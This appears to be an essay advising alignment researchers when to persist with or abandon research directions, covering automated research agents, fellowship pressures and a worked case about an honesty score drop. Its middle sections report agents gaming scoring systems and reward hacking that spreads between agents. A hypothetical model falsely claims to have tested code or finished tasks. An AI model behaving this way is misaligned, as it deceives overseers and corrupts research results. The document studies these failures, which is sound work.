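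Soares gave a different argument in early 2023. He suspects that alignment needs a lot of serial time, meaning years of work that have to follow one another, because its best researchers don't "stack", so having four times as many wouldn't cut the time to about a quarter. Each new person who can lead a research direction starts a new one, and helpers can perhaps double that person's speed. In his simplest version, every direction would take 30 years to succeed, so no number of newcomers could bring the date forward. He accepts that in practice some directions are shorter than others, so extra people help a little.

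Suppose a research direction is equally likely to take one researcher any time between 10 and 50 years, so the average is 30. If four researchers start separate directions together, the first success takes 18 years on average. If four people could divide a 30-year direction between them, they would finish it in seven and a half years. Even with 39 researchers on separate directions, the first success would take 11 years on average.

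This is a good reason to start early and not interrupt the work, but it supports a long commitment only if there is enough time. If the shortest research direction takes ten years and AGI is five years away, a patient researcher will also be too late. The argument then supports slowing AI down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has urged companies to slow down voluntarily.

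### What research agents finish unaided

Research agents may also bring the deadline closer. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an assessment by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR hadn't run a controlled experiment, so the cause is uncertain.

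OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers the research tasks the company's staff hand to agents. The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed these tasks without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Some of the rise could therefore come from people learning which tasks to hand over.

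### Cheap tests support two opposite conclusions

If agents make tests quick and easy to run, a researcher can try ideas that would never have justified a week of work. Dropping candidates early, as successive halving does, also saves the most effort when there are many of them. So agents seem to strengthen the case for a wide, fast search.

The opposite conclusion is that agents make choosing questions and interpreting results the bottleneck, so researchers should spend longer on them. Suppose a researcher needs one day to choose an idea, five to test it and one to interpret the result. They get through five ideas in 35 working days. If agents cut testing to half a day, they get through 14, but the share of their time spent choosing and interpreting rises from 29% to 80%. Even instant tests would only raise the total to 17. After the first large gain, better questions would help the researcher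 more than faster tests.

This holds only while people do the choosing and interpreting. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised their agents' judgement and credited humans with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But The Rundown AI also reports that they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and that one researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

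The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 essay that some alignment research will be easier to automate than the rest. People can train an AI on a task, or keep adjusting it, if they can tell when it has done the task well. Success is easiest to judge when a single number measures it. It is harder to judge in ordinary experimental science, where somebody has to interpret the results, but scientists have usually come to agree eventually. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about automating alignment work that gets feedback from experiments.

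On this view, agents will take over Perez's kind of work before Wentworth's. That could be a reason for people to move to slow conceptual questions, which agents won't yet be working on. But Carlsmith would use the automated experimenters to test ways of checking conceptual research, and then automate conceptual research too. A person who spends ten years on concepts might then be doing work that an AI could soon do faster. The choice depends partly on whether researchers can build an AI as good as the best human alignment experts without first making major conceptual advances that no experiment can check. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can. If he is wrong, people will have to make those advances themselves, and Soares's worry about serial time applies in full.

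### Agents that do alignment research

Two teams at Anthropic have since given agents alignment problems whose solutions can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, which resembles humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. A method's score was the fraction it closed of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong student trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and that student 80%, a method that scores 0.23 produces a model that is right 64.6% of the time, and a score of 0.97 corresponds to 79.4%.

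Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, sharing findings and code, reached 0.97 in five more days for about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total, about seven times as many as two people working eight hours a day for a week.

The gains held only partly outside the original task, which was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. The best method also worked for judging maths and code. A second method worked for maths but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were poor there. A third method, which the team tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

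In less formal trials, Wen and colleagues also noticed that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and full training than when they had no prescribed sequence. Agents that chose their own steps first ran quick, small tests of any assumption that an idea depended on, much as Steinhardt advises. The team also argues against automatic search that judges ideas only by their scores, because it might drop a whole direction after one bad run. An agent that read the training logs could find that a poor setting had caused the failure, correct it and try again.

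Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August, tested for wider gains more strictly. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each one, the agents went through the following steps:

1. Four agents surveyed earlier research on the problem.
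2. Five more, running Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, so that they couldn't change the explanation afterwards.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by training on the test questions.
4. Each approved method trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests and checked that it hadn't lost general ability.
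5. The agents posted their results, read one another's and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents never knew about. The methods chosen for wider testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and almost always reduced the misbehaviour in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. Using several tests seems to have been important, since the gains didn't carry over when agents worked on only one.

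The team also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, allowing up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the comparison isn't fair. In a more informative comparison, the agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own in 30 others. The two groups of runs did about equally well.

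Agents didn't always try a wide range of ideas when ideas were easy to test, either. In the April experiment, agents without assigned directions soon settled on a few approaches, and those given different starting directions did better. In the August experiment, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique, but Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of ideas and the scores.

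Both teams expect people to matter more where no good test exists. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Consistent with this, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that humans still played a pivotal part when agents created new benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which argues that agents can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets their mistakes pass unnoticed.

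The agents' speed also depended on the problem. Five agents could score 150 methods in two days because each training run took half an hour. If a failure appeared only after an AI had worked for three days, the five agents would need 90 days to run 150 tests. Chen and colleagues worry that progress on such failures will fall behind progress in AI's abilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest studying which quick measurements predict the slow ones and when to stop an experiment early. Even automated researchers will therefore have to decide how long to persist.

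### How cheating spreads between agents

Running many quick experiments also gives agents many chances to cheat. Wen and colleagues' agents could submit answers for scoring without limit, and some changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score through random variation.

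Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's code, 94% cheated after seeing in the record that a teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

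Other models differed widely. Seeing one accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time. Vaid tested only programming problems with a single bad test, so the rates may be quite different in research. But both Anthropic teams relied on the same kind of sharing. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the improvement fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of what was possible, though they ran each version only once.

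If several agents have all read the same record, their matching results aren't independent confirmation. A group would do better to have a fresh agent repeat the most promising experiment without access to the others' work. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents that hadn't seen a cheat.

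## Which kinds of work and which researchers does each approach suit?

AI agents have made many tests less work to run, but researchers still have to decide how long to stay with a question. The arguments for each approach depend on facts about the particular project, which a researcher can usually check in an afternoon.

### Six things to check

1. How long does one test take, and what does it cost? *The serious people are in War Mode*, an account by a participant in the MATS mentoring programme, gives a computing budget of $1,000 per person per week, which MATS planned to double. Over 12 weeks, $12,000 would pay for 6,000 tests at $2 each but only six training runs at $2,000. A few participants who used reinforcement learning spent roughly $40,000 or more in three months. Someone who can afford six runs should think much longer before each one.
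2. Do good directions show early signs? The researcher can look at similar projects that eventually worked and note when the first encouraging result appeared. A lack of results is strong evidence against a direction only where good ones usually produce them early.
3. Can anyone measure success? The researcher should write down a result that would count and ask a sceptical colleague whether they would accept it.
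4. Is the question well posed? One test is to give a written version to a capable person who hasn't worked on it. If they can't start without a long conversation, it probably isn't.
5. How many untouched problems lie nearby? A general feeling that the field is full of opportunities isn't enough. The researcher should be able to name two or three projects they could start this week.
6. What would a wrong conclusion cost? Suppose a result has a 10% chance of being wrong, and colleagues will spend 60 days building on it. A two-day check that would expose the error saves six days on average. If they will spend only five days on it, the check saves half a day and isn't worth doing.

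Quick tests, early signs of whether a project is working, a clear measure of success and good alternatives are all reasons to leave a project early. Late signs and a lack of alternatives are reasons to stay. If a mistake would have serious consequences, the researcher should also stay after a good result to find out whether it is real. When these factors conflict, it makes sense to clarify the research question first if it is unclear, because even many quick tests can't answer a question that hasn't been defined.

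### Applying the checks to five kinds of work

The table gives defaults for typical projects. If a project differs from others of its kind, the six checks are a better guide.

| Kind of work | Typical conditions | Better default | Guards against | Invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing model behaviour | Tests take minutes or hours, and many questions are untouched | Run many quick tests and drop weak leads within days | Rabbit holes | Streetlighting and false reassurance |
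| Developing training methods | Success has a score, but runs can be expensive | Start with the cheapest version and try several before dropping the idea | Building a costly system around a bad idea | Improving the score without improving the model |
| Explaining one odd behaviour | Tests are quick, but no score shows when the explanation is complete | Run quick tests on one question for weeks, with regular reviews | Accepting the first plausible explanation | Explaining a quirk that doesn't matter |
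| Reverse-engineering a network | Measurements are quick, but understanding may take months | Stay for months and test a prediction every few weeks | Premature abandonment | Understanding a network that teaches little about others |
| Conceptual theory | The question may still be unclear, and experiments may not help | Stay for years if funding allows, with frequent criticism | Streetlighting | Years in which nobody can recognise progress |

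When researchers test model behaviour, choosing the wrong question usually does little harm. Perez says in *How I select alignment research projects* that he doesn't have particularly strong intuitions about alignment. His way of choosing projects suits researchers who run experiments quickly and have no firm view about what the field is missing. But if a company will rely on a reassuring score when deciding whether to release a model, a mistake does more harm and the researcher should slow down.

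A failed training method is harder to interpret. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, warns that a promising idea may seem not to work at all if one detail is wrong. During his doctoral work, he wanted a simulated humanoid robot to learn to run. He tried Q-learning, which estimates how good each possible action is, but dropped it because he concluded that it didn't suit the task. Many researchers took up Q-learning after DeepMind used it successfully on Atari games, but Schulman kept working on the same goal with policy gradient methods, which adjust the robot's behaviour directly. These methods got the robot running and later led to PPO, one of his best-known algorithms.

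OpenAI's investigation into its models' mentions of goblins shows why it can be worth explaining an odd behaviour. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit grew gradually and didn't show up as a sudden fall in a test score. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a training reward for good answers had accidentally favoured such metaphors. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Further training then spread the habit to other modes.

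Comparing personalities is quick once somebody thinks of it, but people first have to take the oddity seriously. OpenAI found the cause after GPT-5.5 had begun training, so GPT-5.5 also had the habit of mentioning goblins, and the company had to instruct its coding tool not to. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a faulty reward could spread a worse habit in the same way.

A researcher reverse-engineering a network can measure it in seconds but still need months to work out how the measurements fit together. Regularly testing predictions helps distinguish slow progress from a dead end. For example, if a group of neurons handles carrying in addition, switching it off should make the network get 47 + 38 wrong but not 42 + 36. Teams like Lindsey's, with early access to new models and a record of good guesses, can wait longer between such tests than newcomers.

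### Conceptual work with short cycles

In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, describes how he combines a long commitment to theory with quick tests. As in the builder/breaker game, he rejects a training method if he can find even one plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people. Looking for such a story is often faster than working out how a real system would behave.

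Christiano also checks the stories. In one method, people chose among models of the world that they could understand. He imagined an AI that predicted events by simulating physics in such detail that people couldn't connect its workings to anything they cared about. He noticed that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But a less extreme version of the story was still possible, so he went back to improving the method.

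Christiano says his research would succeed if he found a precise method for which he couldn't construct a failure story, and that somebody should then build it. It would also succeed if he combined the failure stories into a general explanation of why alignment could be impossible. In 2021 he gave himself a 25 to 50% chance of finding a strategy that seemed to work. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments mattered, so he wanted others to run experiments in parallel.

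ARC's later work shows how a vague question can become well posed. One of its problems is to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. A very small example is a single artificial neuron that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs follow a standard bell curve, a formula gives the neuron's exact average output, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random samples is typically off by about 0.06.

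*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, reports that ARC can now do this for simple networks with several layers, using less computation on average than sampling. The problem is clear enough that ARC can give other versions of it to outside academics. Other parts of the research are still vague. ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use the structure that training adds to a network, and the researcher writes that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". Nobody has managed to state precisely how to detect that a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, and ARC has mostly set that question aside.

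A theorist can use the same signs to decide whether to stay with a question. A good sign is that part of the question becomes clear enough to hand to a stranger within a year or so, and a bad sign is that the same part is still vague after several attempts. Long commitment can also make a bad starting assumption harder to notice. TsviBT warns in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* that people often go years without questioning important assumptions, and by then have built their research lives around them.

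### Too little testing or too little explanation

The better approach also depends on the mistakes a researcher tends to make. Lawrence Chan's *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* (2023) describes two opposite mistakes. Some newcomers read a few papers, form an ambitious hypothesis and plan for months, then find that the methods they were counting on don't work. Others trust only experimental results and refuse to form a detailed model of what causes what, so they search almost blindly, make small improvements and follow whatever is popular.

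Chan's impression was that people from the online forums where much alignment theory appears tended to test too little, while academic and industry researchers tended to explain too little. He says he has made both mistakes himself. He accepts a formal theory as contact with reality if it is detailed enough for someone to prove new and non-trivial theorems, because the theory can then show that its inventor was wrong.

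He gives three reasons why people put off testing, with examples from his own work:

- They think good ideas are scarce, so they keep polishing the one they have. Chan spent a month on a network that treated sentences as trees, mostly fixing code. He thinks small tests would have shown him much sooner that the idea was wrong.
- They trust published work too much. He spent several months on a project that relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to represent their own uncertainty. A colleague later found that many of the algorithms, including his, often failed on very simple examples.
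- They dislike tedious work. He once put off experiments for a month and a half because of the fiddly details.

His remedies include testing a project's weakest points first, working with people who suggest obvious tests, and trying ideas on toy examples. The AI researcher Scott Emmons replied that improvements on toy examples often don't carry over to real networks. For a new training method, he would spend almost no time on toy examples and run the simplest informative test on a realistic model. Chan agreed in an added note that toy results aren't enough. Toy results are more useful for showing that an idea fails, or for clarifying a concept, than for showing that a method will work at full scale.

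Chan reviewed the essay in December 2024. He thought the advice had held up but no longer actively recommended the post, partly because others had since written similar ones. He also thought the community had moved strongly towards experiments. AI had advanced quickly, tests for dangerous abilities had become a major activity, and junior researchers knew that Anthropic wanted people who could produce results fast. If he is right, a typical newcomer today may need more encouragement to explain results than to run experiments, although nobody seems to have measured how readily newcomers do either.

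### Which advice to ignore

Nanda warns that some readers get stuck in rabbit holes, while others never start because they are waiting for a perfect opportunity. He tells readers to take the advice that addresses their own weakness and ignore the rest, and thinks they probably know which weakness they have. But they may be wrong, since someone who abandons every project after two weeks may think they are being decisive.

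A researcher's record of past work is a better guide. Schulman thinks switching problems too often is a more common mistake than switching too rarely, and he suggests that researchers look back over several months of their work. He expects many small dead ends, but thinks most of the time should have gone to projects that produced something, such as a paper or a blog post. If a large share went to half-finished projects abandoned for newer ideas, he advises working on following through.

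The same record can show other habits. For example, three researchers might each look back over 26 weeks. The first spent 15 weeks on four projects and left each when something newer came along, so this researcher should finish the next project. The second spent 20 weeks planning and ran no tests, and should run a rough test tomorrow. The third spent 22 weeks on a single question and can't name anything learned in the last eight weeks, which is a good reason to leave that question.

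Nanda recommends that newcomers to interpretability spend no more than a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on projects that last one to five days each. After that, he suggests working in sprints of one or two weeks and normally switching projects after each sprint unless the current one is going very well. A project that keeps going well can grow into long-term work.

He chooses this order because people learn fastest when they get feedback quickly. They can find out within hours whether they wrote an experiment correctly, but they need weeks to learn whether they were right to continue with a direction, and months to learn whether an idea was good. Four weeks of three-day projects let someone practise starting, testing and finishing six or seven times, while a six-month project lets them do so once.

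The rule of moving on by default is partly a way to train researchers. An experienced researcher who followed it for years would drop every direction that takes more than two weeks to show promise. The rule may also be too strict for people from distant fields, since papers in unfamiliar areas tend to do worse at first.

The choice also depends on funding and regular feedback. A researcher with three months of funding can't sensibly choose a direction that usually produces no results for ten months, however patient they are. Someone with two years of funding and a critic who will read their work every week can take that risk much more easily.

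### Pressure to have something to show

Fellowships, which give many newcomers their first research experience, favour speed whether or not it suits the question. *Applying to MATS* describes an initial programme of 12 weeks and cites more than 160 papers and 7,800 citations as part of the organisation's record. If a participant needs two weeks to choose a project and two to write it up, eight remain for research. That is enough for four two-week attempts or one two-month investigation, but not for a question that takes ten weeks to show the first signs of progress.

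More time helps researchers. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, many participants said the extension after the main programme was often the only time they produced work that others could easily judge. One of them, Sara Price, valued the extra time to explore independently.

Employers add to the pressure. Anthropic says it cares much more about applicants' ability to carry out research than about their credentials, and it hired over 35% of its past fellows. This is a sensible way to find people who can do experiments, but it gives fellows a strong reason to choose a project that will show this ability by the end of the summer. Similarly, the AI researcher Jason Wei writes in *Practicing AI research* that at first he just wanted as many conference acceptances as possible, and he thinks this led to some of his incremental work in 2021.

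Fellows can also find it easier to produce a paper than to admit they are confused. Someone who has spoken individually with about 75 fellows, most of them in AI governance, thinks a large share couldn't explain from first principles why they believe AI is dangerous. Fellows feel uncomfortable saying so to a mentor or a room of impressive peers, so the most confused may be the least likely to mention it. The suggested remedy is for each fellow to have a second goal besides the paper, which is to be able to explain to an intelligent outsider one specific way AI could cause a catastrophe.

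The same person acknowledges that doing research may be the best way to gain this understanding. A programme that produces papers is probably better than one that leaves thirty people confused and without papers. But a fellow who can't say why a project matters has no good basis for deciding whether to continue it, other than whether it will be ready in time.

### When an honesty score drops

In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a chatbot on 10,000 examples of helpful programming advice. On a test of 500 questions, the chatbot gave honest answers 90% of the time before this training and 82% afterwards. Nobody knows why, and the company wants to use the same examples for its next model. A researcher has two weeks to investigate.

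On Monday, the researcher looks for bugs by reading all 90 failed answers. In 15 of them, the test program cut the model off mid-answer, and the scoring program counted the fragment as dishonest. The newly trained model was affected more because it writes longer answers. With a higher length limit, the scores are 90% and 85%, so the bug caused three of the eight missing points.

On Tuesday, the researcher checks whether the difference is noise. Two equally honest models would differ by five points or more on a test of this size only about 2% of the time, but a team that runs many tests will sometimes see such a difference. The researcher therefore tries both models on 2,000 new questions and again gets 90% and 85%, so it is no longer plausible that the difference came from the chance selection of questions.

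On Wednesday and Thursday, the team repeats the training with four new random seeds, because the first model's low score may have been bad luck. The seed determines, among other things, the order in which a model sees its examples. The four new runs score 84%, 85%, 86% and 89%, while three models trained on the same amount of ordinary text score 89%, 90% and 91%. The drop therefore seems to come from these examples and not from extra training in general. If the four new runs had scored about 90%, the researcher could have discarded the original model as unlucky and stopped there.

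By Friday, the researcher has noticed that in about 600 of the examples, the assistant says it tested its code when nothing shows that it did. Perhaps the model has learned to make such claims. A quarter of the 2,000 questions ask about the model's own actions. Before looking at the scores for those questions separately, the researcher predicts in writing that they will account for at least two-thirds of the lost honest answers. If honesty had declined equally on all questions, they would account for about a quarter.

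The model gave 100 fewer honest answers after training, 80 of them on questions about its own actions. Its score on these questions fell from 90% to 74%. The prediction was right, and the researcher can't have adjusted it to fit the results.

The following Monday, a colleague who has taken no part reviews the data without hearing the preferred explanation and suggests a more boring one. The assistant could run code in the training examples but can't in the test, so the model may simply be mistaken about what it has done. If so, letting it run code during the test should solve the problem.

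The team tests both explanations over the next three days. Letting the model run code raises its score on these questions only from 74% to 76%, which could be chance. Removing the 600 suspicious examples and retraining with three seeds gives scores of 87%, 88% and 89%. Removing 600 other examples at random makes no difference, so the suspicious examples now look like the main cause.

On the second Friday, the team has to decide whether to stop. It helps to agree beforehand on what various results would mean.

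| What the team finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The retrained model is also honest on tests that other people wrote | Leave out the examples, write a short report and stop |
| The model still makes false claims in a setting that matters for release | Stay for a month or two, as long as tests keep ruling out explanations |
| No explanation works, but the drop appears in every run and in larger models | Stay if somebody can name a test that would separate the remaining explanations |
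| Two more weeks rule out nothing, and nobody can name such a test | Stop, keep the models and data, and record what would justify returning |

Suppose the team now gives the retrained model 100 programming tasks that take several hours each. The model falsely claims to have finished 20 of them, up from 8 before any of this training. Removing the examples fixed the result on the original test, but apparently not the behaviour the company cares about most. The team can justify spending months on the problem because it has a repeatable effect and a specific place to look, and a release depends on the answer.

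The team should still review the work every two weeks and ask which explanation it has ruled out since the last review. It would be especially encouraging if the researcher could inspect a new set of examples and predict, before anyone trains on it, how often the resulting model will make false claims. If the company decides not to use this kind of training, the question may no longer be worth the time. If the researcher is a fellow with four weeks left, they could publish the two-week result, say that the long tasks remain unexplained, and hand the models and data to someone who can stay.
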